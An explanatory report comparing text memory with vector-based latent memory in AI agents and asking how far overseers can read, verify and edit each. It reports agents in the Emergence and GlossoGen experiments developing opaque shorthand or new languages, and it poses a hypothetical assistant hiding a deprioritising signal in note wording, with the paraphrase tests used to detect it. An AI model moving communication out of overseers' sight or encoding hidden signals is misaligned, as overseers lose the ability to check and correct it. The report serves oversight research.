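# Can people read an AI model's memory when it is stored as vectors instead of text?

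## What is latent memory, and what would it mean to read it?

Latent memory is information that a language model stores as lists of numbers and uses directly, without turning it back into words. Text memory, the more familiar alternative, consists of notes, summaries or files in ordinary language, which the model processes like any other text. Both carry information from one step or conversation to a later one. Anyone can open a text memory and read it, but it is much less clear whether people can do something comparable with latent memory, partly because "reading" a memory can mean several different things.

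### From words to vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes with numbers, so it first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the token's embedding. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, as its running example. LLaMA-3-8B's table has 128,000 rows, one per token, and each row holds 4,096 numbers. The table does not change after training, so a token starts with the same embedding wherever it appears.

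The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-3-8B), and each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for every position in the text. Unlike the embedding, the activation at the word "email" depends on the words before it, so it can carry some information about whose email it is and what it is for. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a path from discrete symbols through continuous vectors and back to symbols. People can read the symbols at both ends, but a single number in one of the vectors between them has no straightforward human meaning.

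Even a model whose memory is entirely written text computes with vectors, which people cannot read. A system with latent memory also keeps some of these vectors and uses them again. Researchers have mostly studied activations, which are vectors that a model computes and then discards. Methods that work on activations may well work on stored memory vectors too, but researchers need to test this.

Information moves between positions through a mechanism called attention. At each layer the model computes three further vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. To produce the output at the current position t, it compares that position's query q with the key k of each position j up to and including t, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

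weight of position j = exp(q · k_j / √d) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all positions up to t

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so it comes mostly from positions whose keys fit the query well.

To write the next token, the model needs a new query, but the keys and values of the earlier positions stay the same. Software stores them in the KV cache (for keys and values) to avoid computing them again. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. For each token, Llama-3-8B stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each 128 numbers long. That makes 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token per layer, and 65,536 per token over all 32 layers. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts this at 0.13 megabytes per token, and at 0.33 megabytes for the larger Llama-3-70B.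 The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and with 128,000 tokens in context, the larger model's cache takes up 42 gigabytes.

Talking to a model does not change its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so once a conversation ends and the software clears the cache, the model keeps nothing from it. Within a conversation, chat programs supply the earlier messages again at each turn, which works until the text outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this statelessness the critical limitation for agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and often over many sessions.

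In their formal description, an agent's action depends on what it currently observes, the task, and a memory signal that the system retrieves from a store. The description doesn't specify the kind of store, which may be a text buffer, a database, a graph or a mixture. How well a person can tell what the agent has retained depends greatly on the form the signal has when it reaches the model.

### Three forms of memory

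Hu and colleagues divide agent memory into three forms according to where it is stored. Token-level memory consists of separate units that people can see, retrieve and revise. Text is the main case, but images and audio frames also count. Parametric memory is stored in the model's weights or in add-on modules with their own weights, and the model uses it implicitly whenever it runs. Latent memory is stored in the model's internal representations, such as KV caches, activations and other continuous vectors.

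The rest of this report compares text memory with latent memory. It leaves out parametric memory, which has its own literature. Storing something new in the model's original weights requires retraining, which is expensive and tends to damage what the weights already store. Hu and colleagues therefore think parametric memory is better suited to broad domain knowledge than to short personal facts.

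The plainest picture of latent memory comes from *ElasticMem* (2026), which describes a common interface for it. Take a prompt of T tokens, look up the embedding E(x) of each token x, and append B further vectors z that never came from the table:

X = [E(x₁), …, E(x_T), z₁, …, z_B]

Each z is a memory vector. It has the same length as an embedding and takes the place of a word's vector in the input, so the model processes it like any other input. LLaMA-3-8B has 128,000 embeddings, but a memory vector doesn't have to match any of them. It can lie anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space around them, so nobody can read it by running the look-up backwards. Designers can produce these vectors in several ways, including training a model to compress a document and trimming an existing cache.

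The KV cache is one of two borderline cases. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes it as parametric memory, along with the weights. Hu and colleagues first place most work on cache management outside agent memory, but later list cache reuse and compression as types of latent memory. Han and colleagues treat the cache as working memory by default, since it speeds up the current session, and as long-term memory only if the system stores it and brings it back in later sessions. In this report, a cache kept for later sessions counts as latent memory.

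The other borderline case is the vector database. Many systems that store notes as text also compute a vector for each note so that they can search the notes by similarity. If the system then pastes the note's text into the prompt, this is still text memory, because the system uses the vector only to find the note and the model never receives it.

### One note in two forms

Suppose an assistant at a software company works with someone called Dana and has to retain three facts about her. As text memory, the note could be:

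> Dana is allergic to penicillin, prefers email, and asked that nothing be deployed on Fridays.

("Deployed" here means released to users, as with a new version of a program.) As latent memory, the same note might take up four memory vectors. The numbers below are invented, and the table leaves out most of each row:

| Invented example | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number | 4th number | … | 4,096th number |
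|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory vector 1 | 0.413 | −1.207 | 0.066 | 0.918 | … | 0.240 |
| Memory vector 2 | −0.785 | 0.031 | 1.142 | −0.209 | … | −0.637 |
| Memory vector 3 | 0.152 | 0.694 | −0.448 | −1.530 | … | 0.071 |
| Memory vector 4 | −0.026 | −0.371 | 0.857 | 0.305 | … | 1.118 |

The example deliberately has four rows for three facts, because a model need not store each fact in its own row. The allergy might be stored mostly in one row or spread across all four, mixed with the preference for email.

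A stored KV cache would be far bulkier. If the sentence, which has fewer than 100 characters, comes to 20 tokens, LLaMA-3-8B's cache for it holds about 1.3 million numbers, or 2.6 megabytes. Whether latent memory is compact therefore depends on how it is made.

Hu and colleagues see the low readability of latent memory as partly an advantage, because it protects private information such as Dana's allergy. But this protection lasts only as long as outsiders cannot recover the text from the vectors, and any tool that lets an overseer read the memory would weaken it.

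### What "readable" has to mean

Asking whether people can "read" a model's memory involves four questions. Is the content legible, meaning that a person can understand it? Is it complete, meaning that it includes everything the model will draw on? Is it faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model actually stores or uses? Is it editable, meaning that a person can change or delete one item with a predictable effect?

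The first two are adapted from research on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, rather than on stored memory. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and separately on coverage, meaning whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. To check the grader, they damaged good reasoning texts. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a made-up language lowered legibility to between zero and half of the maximum. Cutting out paragraphs or a key step lowered coverage, though what remained often stayed easy to read. The test shows that legibility and coverage can differ, but not how often they do in practice, because the researchers did the damage themselves.

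Their rubric for legibility allows no outside aid. By that standard, memory stored as vectors would be illegible, because nobody can read the table above unaided. A more useful standard allows the reader to use a tool, as long as they say which one. The tool's mistakes then also need checking.

A memory can be legible and still incomplete. Suppose the assistant's written note mentions only the allergy and the preference for email, while the Friday request is stored in a saved KV cache from the original conversation, which the system reloads each morning. Dana's manager can understand the whole note and still not know why the assistant holds back a release on Friday. The table of vectors is complete if the assistant can use its four rows to answer correctly about all three facts, but the manager still cannot read it.

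"Complete" could also mean complete as a record of what happened. Han and colleagues point out that once a system has reduced events to text, later retrieval may return a plausible summary in place of the evidence behind it. If the summary drops the Friday request and no other copy exists, the note is a poor record of the conversation but still a complete account of what the assistant can act on. An overseer needs that account to predict the assistant's behaviour. Dana, who made the request, would probably care more about whether the note records what was said.

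Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish. A tool might translate the four vectors into English and report the three facts correctly, but add that Dana works in the Berlin office, which is false and appears nowhere in the memory. The translation is legible and complete, and the invented sentence looks just like the true ones. Text memory can also be unfaithful, though more subtly. If the assistant emails everybody by default, the line about Dana's preference is accurate but has no effect on what the assistant does. Emmons and colleagues leave faithfulness out of their scores because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure it directly. Researchers can at least test memory indirectly by removing the line, running the assistant again and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

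That check depends on editability, meaning that somebody can remove one line and nothing else. Suppose Dana now prefers the phone. In the text note, someone replaces one word. With the vectors, even a perfect translation might not help, because someone could know that the four rows contain "prefers email" without knowing which numbers to change, or whether changing them would disturb the record of the allergy. Han and colleagues ask whether people can correct an obsolete or harmful memory without side effects. They rate external stores such as text as the strongest for tracing where an item came from and for logging deletions, and internal memory, including KV caches, as the weakest for audit and deletion. These ratings are a survey's judgement, not a measurement, but they fit how the two forms work.

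People can still have some control over a memory they can't read. An administrator can delete the whole file of vectors, and if no other copy exists, the assistant will predictably lose everything it had on Dana, including the allergy. Editing a text file, meanwhile, changes what the assistant does only if the model works from that file. If the system saved a KV cache of the old note to avoid recomputing it, someone can correct the file to "prefers the phone", but the system can reload the old cache and the assistant will keep sending email.

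## How readable is memory written in ordinary language?

Text memory is the standard for judging vector memory, but it is an imperfect one. Someone who has read all of an assistant's notes may still not know whether they are correct or how the assistant will use them.

### How assistants keep notes

The simplest text memory is a file that software adds to the prompt at the start of each session. Dana's three facts would fit easily in such a file. Once an assistant has thousands of notes, the software usually keeps them in a database, searches for those that seem relevant to the current request, and adds only those to the prompt. Long tasks often need summaries as well. When a conversation is about to outgrow the context window, a model summarises it, and the work continues from the summary without the original messages.

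Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, describes memory as a life cycle. The system first turns parts of a conversation into summaries, structured facts or embeddings for search. A stored note has no effect until the system retrieves it and places it in the prompt. The system periodically merges notes into fewer ones, and it forgets some by deleting them or ranking them lower. Gou lists a risk for each step. Writing can make an error or a sensitive detail permanent, merging can lose details and conditions, and deletion is hard to verify because other stored items may derive from the deleted note.

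Who can read the notes depends on the product. The company that runs the assistant can open Dana's file, while Dana sees only what her settings page displays. The company could also encrypt a text summary before passing it to a customer's software, so that the customer holds a memory only the company can read. Unlike the barrier to reading vectors, both of these are the company's choices, and it could remove them without new research.

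### Why the words keep their human meaning

Models mostly use English words with their ordinary meanings, although in principle they could use them as a private code. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes an argument for this from Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. To predict what follows "allergic to" in a doctor's letter, it helps to use the words as the doctor did. When the same model later writes for its own use, it draws on the same vocabulary and learned associations, so "allergic" very probably keeps its ordinary meaning.

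Brown-Cohen and colleagues were writing about chains of thought, but their reasoning also applies to notes, since the same model writes both. It doesn't apply to memory vectors, because human writing contains none, so predicting human writing doesn't tie them to human meanings.

The argument depends on how developers train a model after the first stage. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to success at a task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want the incentives in this later training to be weak, and they consider an incentive that pushes directly against ordinary usage worse than one unrelated to it. For memory, a developer could create a harmful incentive by rewarding an agent for finishing tasks and penalizing it for every token in its notes. The agent would then score better by dropping grammar and using one short word for a long idea, as long as it could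 understand its own shorthand in the next session.

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two agents to negotiate with each other and gave no reward for staying in grammatical English. The messages became repetitive strings that scored well in the negotiation but read like nonsense, according to SmarterArticles' commentary *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). The researchers then changed the training to keep the language humanlike.

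Sheffield and colleagues accept that words can drift in this way. They still count a model's text as "natural-language-rooted" after ordinary reinforcement learning, even with heavy penalties for length, and even if the text becomes illegible in practice. They chose this permissive standard to separate today's text-writing models from more radical designs. So we can classify a system by knowing that it stores its memory as text, but someone still has to check whether people can read what the trained model writes.

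### Scores for legibility and coverage

The clearest measurements come from reasoning, not from stored memory. Besides checking their grader on damaged texts, Emmons and colleagues used it on five models from 2025. The models answered hard questions, including expert-level science problems, visual puzzles and competition mathematics, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, did the grading. The figures are averages, as a percentage of the maximum score:

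| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No piece of reasoning scored below half marks for legibility. The weakest texts lost points because they were circular or convoluted, and the grader found no codes in them. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, which loses points because the rubric requires the language of the question. Coverage scores were slightly lower than legibility scores. DeepSeek-R1's text sometimes lacked most of the calculations the answer required, and GPT-OSS sometimes gave a final answer that its reasoning never mentioned.

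These high scores come from favourable cases. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions because a model has to write out its steps to solve them, whereas it could answer an easy question first and explain its answer afterwards. They tested how models write by default, not how they write when trying to evade a reader. They also warn that the scores may be too high for other kinds of task, since nobody yet knows all the ways illegible text can arise. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results, but it comes from the same company as the first.

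A model's notes could be harder for people to read than its reasoning. A model usually has plenty of room to reason but limited space for notes, and the notes are often meant for another session of the same model, which can easily follow shorthand that would puzzle a person.

### When agents develop a shorthand

The best-known case of agents drifting away from plain English comes from Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York. Robert Booth reported it in the Guardian on 15 September 2026. The results concern messages between agents, not memory files, although the agents kept memories throughout. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, a simulated world where agents have persistent memory and more than 120 tools and can run for weeks.

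The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, by Russian journalists who read the laboratory's full report, describes the later experiment in detail. The researchers set up eight worlds with ten agents in each. Seven worlds used models from a single developer, and the eighth used models from several. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted on shared decisions. Most worlds ran for 16 days. Nobody told the agents to invent a language, but some coined expressions that others then adopted.

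La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* counts how often agents used some of these phrases. In the mixed world, "cold read" came to mean an independent check, and agents used it 1,472 times. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used "clean null" 863 times for the verified absence of a signal, which they treated as evidence. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the phrase presumably means that the paper became more accurate with each of three reviews.

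The Insider reports that, by the laboratory's measure, 40% of messages in the Gemini world were opaque, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. La Nación gives higher figures for the first days, about 55%, 50% and over 40%, and says that the worlds running on Qwen, a Chinese model, and Mistral, a French one, mostly stayed below 5%. La Nación describes the opaque messages as ones the researchers could not understand. According to The Insider, however, language models rated the messages and were told to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover each one's general meaning. If that is correct, the percentages are estimates of what people would fail to follow, not counts of messages that people tried and failed to follow.

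Each developer's models ran in a single world of their own, so a difference between Gemini and Qwen might come from an early event in one world. SmarterArticles reported that, as of late September, neither of the laboratory's two papers had been peer reviewed, and Emergence had not released the full transcripts that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis.

It is also unclear why the agents wrote like this. Niall Curry, a linguist at Birmingham, suggested to the Guardian that agents might be saving computation, according to the Czech public broadcaster ČT24. That fits the GPT-5.5 agents, which cut grammar and shortened their messages. It fits the Gemini agents badly, because their messages grew longer and filled with jargon, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. In the same report, Satya Nitta, who heads the laboratory, says there is clear evidence that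 the agents were trying to be less transparent than expected. His laboratory's paper is more cautious, and notes that shared jargon is not in itself a sign of deliberate concealment. The examples mostly support the paper. SmarterArticles points out that the line about the cold hands makes sense to anyone who has learned what "cold read" means, though La Nación lists a few phrases that even the researchers could not understand.

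If agents talk like this for weeks, they will probably write their notes in the same terms. People could still read these notes with a glossary, and they could check any entry against what else the agents said when they used the term and what they did next.

A glossary may not be enough where agents have a stronger reason to be brief. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency in which each knew only part of the situation and all could communicate only a limited amount. When they also had a postmortem stage to review how things had gone, the more capable models developed new, non-English languages with productive grammar rules. New agents could learn these languages, and sometimes so could models too weak to invent one. This evidence again concerns messages, but a language that newcomers can learn could also appear in a file that one session leaves for the next. People would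 then recognize the symbols in the text memory without understanding what they mean.

### Gaps and clutter

Even plain notes contain only what the system selected to store. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several systems make that selection. The test used 30 conversations of 15 to 40 turns each, with about 1,500 candidate facts, each labeled as worth keeping or not. It measured recall, the share of facts worth keeping that a system stored, and precision, the share of stored facts that were worth keeping.

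MemGPT, which weighs how recent a fact is and how important a model judges it to be, stored only a third of the facts worth keeping, compared with 28% for random selection. A-mem, which has a language model write tags, keywords and other attributes for each fact, stored all of them, but 63% of what it stored was not worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues' own system, A-MAC, stored 97% of the facts worth keeping, but 58% of its memory was not worth keeping. They ran the comparison themselves on a test set of only 225 candidates, so the gap between A-mem and A-MAC may not mean much. With any of these systems, an overseer would be reading a memory that either had large gaps or consisted mostly of facts not worth keeping.

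Excess text makes a memory harder to read even if every sentence in it is clear. The agents in the Emergence experiment produced 7.86 million words of conversation. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, to read a little over two weeks of activity. In practice, people would search the text or have another model summarise it. Either method can miss things, so reading text at this scale raises some of the same problems as reading vectors through a translator.

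Many systems leave the decision about what to store entirely to a language model, which makes it hard to find out later why a fact is missing. A-MAC is easier to audit. It gives each candidate fact m a score,

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

and stores the fact if the score reaches a threshold. U is the fact's likely usefulness, C its support in the conversation, N its novelty, R how recently someone mentioned it, and T a value for its type, which is higher for lasting preferences than for passing moods. The weights w add up to one. Anyone can look up the five values for a rejected fact, although a language model supplies the rating for U.

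The support score C is meant to keep invented facts out of memory. It measures the longest sequence of words that the candidate fact shares, in order, with something in the conversation. A claim that Dana works in Berlin would score low if nobody mentioned Berlin. But suppose Dana wrote "Dana is allergic to penicillin" and the system proposes to store "Dana is not allergic to penicillin". All five of her words appear in the right order, so the false note scores close to the maximum. Such measures can catch wholly invented facts, but they are poor at catching small, dangerous distortions of real ones.

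Summarizing also loses information. Suppose Dana actually asked that nothing go out on Fridays until the new tests were in place. After one round of merging, the note might contain only the ban on Fridays, without the condition, the date or Dana's name. The assistant would then follow the rule indefinitely, and its manager couldn't tell from the note who made the rule or when it should end. Gou calls this breaking the evidence chain, but warns that keeping everything slows the system and adds noise.

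Text memory still has an advantage in completeness for an overseer who only needs to predict the assistant. If the software clears the conversation and keeps only the note, anything the assistant later knows about Dana must have come from the note. The overseer can confirm this by checking that the software keeps no other store, such as a saved KV cache, without having to interpret any vectors.

### Whether the model uses what it stored

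A note in the file may never reach the model. If Dana's manager asks the assistant to schedule a release and doesn't mention Dana, the search may not return her note. Someone can detect this by logging which notes the software retrieves. It is harder to tell whether the model uses a note once it is in the prompt. Models do not use all parts of a long input equally well, as Gou points out, and they are more likely to overlook something in the middle. So a person who reads the whole file may expect the assistant to respect a request that, in a given session, doesn't affect what it does.

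A model could also use the wording of a note to carry information that the note's ordinary meaning does not contain. Suppose the assistant has learned to list a medical fact first whenever it considers the person a low priority. Dana's note begins with her allergy, so her requests go to the back of the queue, and an overseer reading the note normally would not see why.

The paraphrase test looks for cases like this. Somebody rewords the note while keeping its meaning, for instance:

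> No releases on Fridays, at Dana's request. Contact her by email. She can't take penicillin.

The assistant then does the same set of tasks with the original note and with the new one. Each version needs many runs, because a model's output can vary even when its input stays the same. If the assistant handles Dana's requests just as slowly with both notes, the delay doesn't depend on how the original was worded. If it handles them faster with the new note, the original wording affected it in a way an ordinary reader would have missed. The new note has to change the order and layout as well as the words, since any of them can carry a signal.

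The rewording test can mislead in both directions. An assistant that ignores the note will pass, because the note doesn't affect its behaviour. A deletion test, which removes the line and checks that something changes, helps catch these cases. A hidden signal could also survive rewording if it lies in which facts the model recorded, because a careful paraphrase keeps all of them. A note with no hidden signal can fail if the paraphrase changes its meaning. For example, an agent might write "cold read" to mean an independent check, and someone rewording the note might take it to mean performing a script without rehearsal. A changed result is therefore a reason to look more closely at both the original wording and the paraphrase.

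Still, any careful reader of English can do the rewording by hand and judge whether the meaning stayed the same, which nobody can do with the four rows of numbers that hold Dana's note in its latent form.

### Correcting a note

After someone corrects Dana's note, a saved KV cache can be out of date, and so can other data derived from the old sentence. The system may have computed a search vector from that sentence, or merged it into a summary of how the whole team likes to communicate. Fully correcting the note requires finding all of these, as does fully deleting it.

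Some systems also keep rewriting their notes after a person has edited them. When a new fact closely resembles a stored one but differs in content, A-MAC merges the two, favouring the one with the higher score. If Dana mentions in passing that she used to prefer email, the system could treat this as conflicting with the corrected note. It would then choose between them using the five values and their weights, which give no priority to a human correction. A developer could fix this by locking corrected notes, which is simple when each fact is a separate line of text.

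## How is memory turned into vectors, and what is gained?

Developers mostly replace readable notes with vectors to save room in the model's input. A written note takes up one position per token, and the model attends to all of them each time it generates a word. If a few vectors could replace several hundred tokens, an assistant could draw on much more of its past without a longer input. Researchers first tried this on instructions and single documents, and later on memory that lasts across sessions. The results below concern vectors given to a model as memory, not activations it computes and discards.

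### Squeezing a text through a few positions

Gist tokens show the mechanism in its simplest form. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) added a new, initially meaningless token to a model's vocabulary. They placed it between an instruction and the material to work on, for example between "Translate this to French" and "The cat". They then changed the attention mask, which sets the positions each token can look back to. The gist token could still attend to the instruction, but later tokens could attend to the gist token and not to the instruction. The instruction could therefore affect the answer only through the keys and values at the gist position, so the model had to learn to store the instruction there.

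It learned this from ordinary training on instructions and answers, with the usual loss:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, memory, input)

The y's are the tokens of the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which means giving each correct token a higher probability. The loss contains no term for compression, but the model still learns to compress because the mask lets it get the instruction only through the memory. After training, the model can compress a new instruction in a single pass. Software can then save the gist token's keys and values and drop the instruction.

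One gist token worked about as well as ten. The test instructions written by people averaged 26 tokens. When ChatGPT compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's answers using one gist token with its answers using the full instruction, it preferred the gist-token answers 45.8% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Human judges preferred them 52.3% of the time, but only 40.6% of the time for a second model, FLAN-T5-XXL. When Mu and colleagues replaced each instruction with its most distinctive keyword, the LLaMA model's figure fell to 24.6%, barely above the 22.2% it got with no instruction.

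Later systems kept this kind of loss but changed what the model has to predict. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoCompressor, which reads a long document in segments of up to 2,048 tokens, with 50 special tokens after each. The model's output vectors at those 50 positions become "summary vectors", which the system places at the start of the input for every later segment. After three full segments, 150 vectors replace 6,144 tokens. The y's in the loss are now the words of the document, so the vectors come to hold whatever helps predict the following segments, including names and dates.

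ICAE, short for in-context autoencoder, also trains the model to give the text back. In the version that Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, tested most, a copy of the model with a small trainable add-on reads up to 512 tokens and produces 128 memory vectors. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, receives these vectors and has to do two things: reproduce the text word for word, and continue it. The training loss mixes the two:

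loss = λ × (loss for reproducing the text) + (1 − λ) × (loss for continuing it)

A λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. A second round of training then teaches the system to answer questions about the texts it has compressed.

### Input vectors or cached states

AutoCompressor and ICAE feed their vectors into the model where word embeddings would go. A gist token's memory is instead a piece of the KV cache, with separate keys and values for every layer. As a result, one position in LLaMA-3-8B's cache is sixteen times the size of one memory vector.

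Chevalier and colleagues estimate that the summary vectors for 10 billion tokens of text take up 5 terabytes, while the keys and values for every token would take up 3,276 terabytes. The text itself, at roughly four characters per token, would fit in about 40 gigabytes. Memory vectors can therefore take up far more disk space than the text they replace, though far less than a full cache of keys and values. Their advantage over text is that the model has fewer positions to attend to.

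Input vectors also give an overseer fewer places to check. All their information enters the model through one short list, in the same space as the embeddings of ordinary words, whereas a cached memory can supply different information at each layer. Input vectors can also be easier to reuse. Ge and colleagues point out that ICAE's vectors work in the unmodified original model, while gist tokens work only in the model specially trained to use them.

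### Memory that outlasts the session

A memory also has to take in new material and find the relevant part of it later. One approach keeps a block of vectors of fixed size and updates it after every turn. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, tried six designs of this general kind, most of which use the rule

new memory = γ × old memory + content of the current turn, spread over the rows

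where γ controls how quickly old content fades. All six recalled something from earlier sessions when the block was large, and three failed when it was a tenth of that size. Since the comparison was with a model that had no memory at all, this shows only that the approach can work. For a reader, it is about the hardest case. Dana's allergy, her preference for email and last week's lunch order would all be added into the same rows, and no row would belong to any one of them.

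*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that keeps the documents separate. An encoder with fixed weights processes each document once, such as one conversation with a user, and turns it into a single vector of 2,560 numbers. The same encoder turns each incoming question into a vector.

A trained module then produces the memory vectors. It begins with 16 vectors of its own, called slots, and adjusts them to the question. The slots then attend to all the stored documents at once. This is the attention described earlier, with the slots supplying the queries and the documents supplying the keys and values. Last, the module converts each slot to 4,096 numbers, the length of a word embedding in the model that will answer, Qwen3-8B:

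16 memory vectors = f(all stored document vectors, question vector)

Qwen3-8B, also unchanged, receives these 16 vectors followed by the question as ordinary text. The number of vectors stays at 16 whether the store holds four documents or a thousand. The researchers trained only the module, first with paraphrases of two million Wikipedia passages as targets, then with 1.3 million questions and summaries, and finally with the training questions of the eight benchmarks they later tested it on.

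Memorilla stores the same kind of vectors that many text memories use only to find a note. It leaves out the words and, for each question, gives the model 16 new vectors that the module produces from the stored ones. An auditor therefore has two sets of vectors to examine: the stored ones, which stay the same, and the 16 produced for each question.

### What the scores measure

The table compares Memorilla with the best of seven methods that give text to the same model, and with the one of those seven that puts the entire collection in the prompt. Scores are out of 100, but the measure differs between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

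| Benchmark | Memorilla | Best text method | Entire text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 (preferences users never state outright) | 44.6 | 28.8 | 27.9 |
| PersonalizationV4 (combining facts about a user) | 66.7 | 67.9 | 59.1 |
| LaMP-4 (headlines in an author's style) | 18.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| LaMP-7 (tweets in a user's style) | 48.4 | 44.1 | 43.7 |
| FactKG (checking claims against a set of facts) | 84.3 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
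| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.0 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about books and film scripts) | 19.3 | 20.5 | 18.0 |
| PubMedQA (questions about short medical abstracts) | 59.0 | 69.0 | 67.0 |

Memorilla leads on five of the eight benchmarks, although its lead on TriviaQA is two questions out of 500. Its module was trained on training questions from every benchmark, while the model used in the text methods was not. Some of its advantage may therefore come from training on the tasks rather than from its memory of the documents.

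A test by Fallahpour and colleagues supports this suspicion. They replaced every stored vector with random noise in a version of the system with a smaller model. With nothing useful in its memory, it still scored 76.7% on FactKG, a true-or-false test of claims, down from 82.6%. They also built a variant whose module isn't given the question, and it scored 78.7% with or without the noise. This variant had evidently learned something about how to answer FactKG questions and made no use of the documents. So memory vectors can carry habits learned in training as well as, or instead of, the contents of the memory. A perfect translation of such a vector might include things that no stored document contains.

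### Vectors on top of a full transcript

Memorilla's test with agents used TextWorld, a set of text games in which a player explores up to 65 rooms, finds and uses objects, and has to reach a goal within 50 turns. After each turn, the system stored that turn as a document and made eight fresh memory vectors, which it placed in front of the prompt. The module started from random weights and learned only from the game score. For each training game, the researchers ran 16 attempts and adjusted the module to make the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

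The agent with trained memory solved 37.5% of the test games in at least one of three attempts, against 25.0% for the same agent with its full history in context. Averaged over all attempts, the success rates were 24.2% and 18.6%. The agent did worse with an untrained module than with no vectors, so the improvement came from what the module learned. Luck could explain part of the gap between 37.5% and 25.0%, because it amounts to five games out of 40, and ten of the 40 were duplicates.

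Both agents also had the written history, so this result doesn't show that vectors can replace text. The trained agent was better at breaking out of loops between rooms it had already visited. Someone reading the transcript would see every room and every move, but not what the eight vectors added to the agent's decision to move on.

### Varying the number of vectors

Memorilla gives every question the same number of vectors, whereas *ElasticMem* varies the number according to how useful each stored item seems. For every item, such as a piece of a past conversation, *ElasticMem* keeps the original text, a search key, and the activations that an unchanged copy of the model computes at the item's last 20 tokens. The stored memory therefore does include activations, although a trained converter changes them before the model receives them.

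To search the store, the model picks one extra token and uses the activation at that token as its query. The token comes from the ordinary vocabulary, but the search uses only its activation, so someone who sees the familiar word in the logs could easily read too much into it.

The search returns between 9 and 21 items, depending on the task. A small network compares them and assigns each one a budget b between 0 and 20. The system then takes each item's last b stored activations, converts them, and inserts them into the input. An item with a budget of 0 adds nothing. The whole process is trained only on task reward, such as whether the final answer was right.

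In one example, the question was how meditation had helped someone with their studies. Items about group projects and studying with peers ranked high in the search but got few vectors. Lower-ranked items that connected meditation with stress, or anxiety with clear thinking, got more. Since the store still holds the text of each item, a person can compare each text with how many vectors it got and see roughly which items the system treated as likely to help.

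The budgets are still only a clue, because they don't show which details the model took from an item. The paper also says that its examples don't establish that any single memory caused a success. A large budget may be a mistake. When the researchers raised the maximum to 40, success in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores, fell from 52.9% to 48.2%. Capping the same model's budgets at 20 raised it to 51.1%.

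### What vectors save, and where text does better

The clearest gain is speed with large collections. With 512 documents of 250 tokens each, Memorilla took 0.74 seconds to answer, while a model reading all of them took 19.9 seconds. With one document there was almost no difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of vectors, because an ordinary search that pastes a few notes into the prompt also avoids reading everything. ICAE cut the time for a batch of eight texts of 2,048 tokens from 24.0 seconds to 7.3, or to 3.9 if the vectors already existed. For short prompts the savings can be slight. Gist tokens reduced computation by up to 40%, but time by only 4.2%.

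Vectors also keep detail that a written summary of the same length drops. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers based on 128 ICAE vectors with answers based on a 128-token summary written by GPT-4 itself. The vector-based answers won 34.1% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. Against answers based on the full text of about 512 tokens, they won 19.6% and lost 45.4%. With 256 vectors, wins and losses against the full text were about even, but this only halved the text's length.

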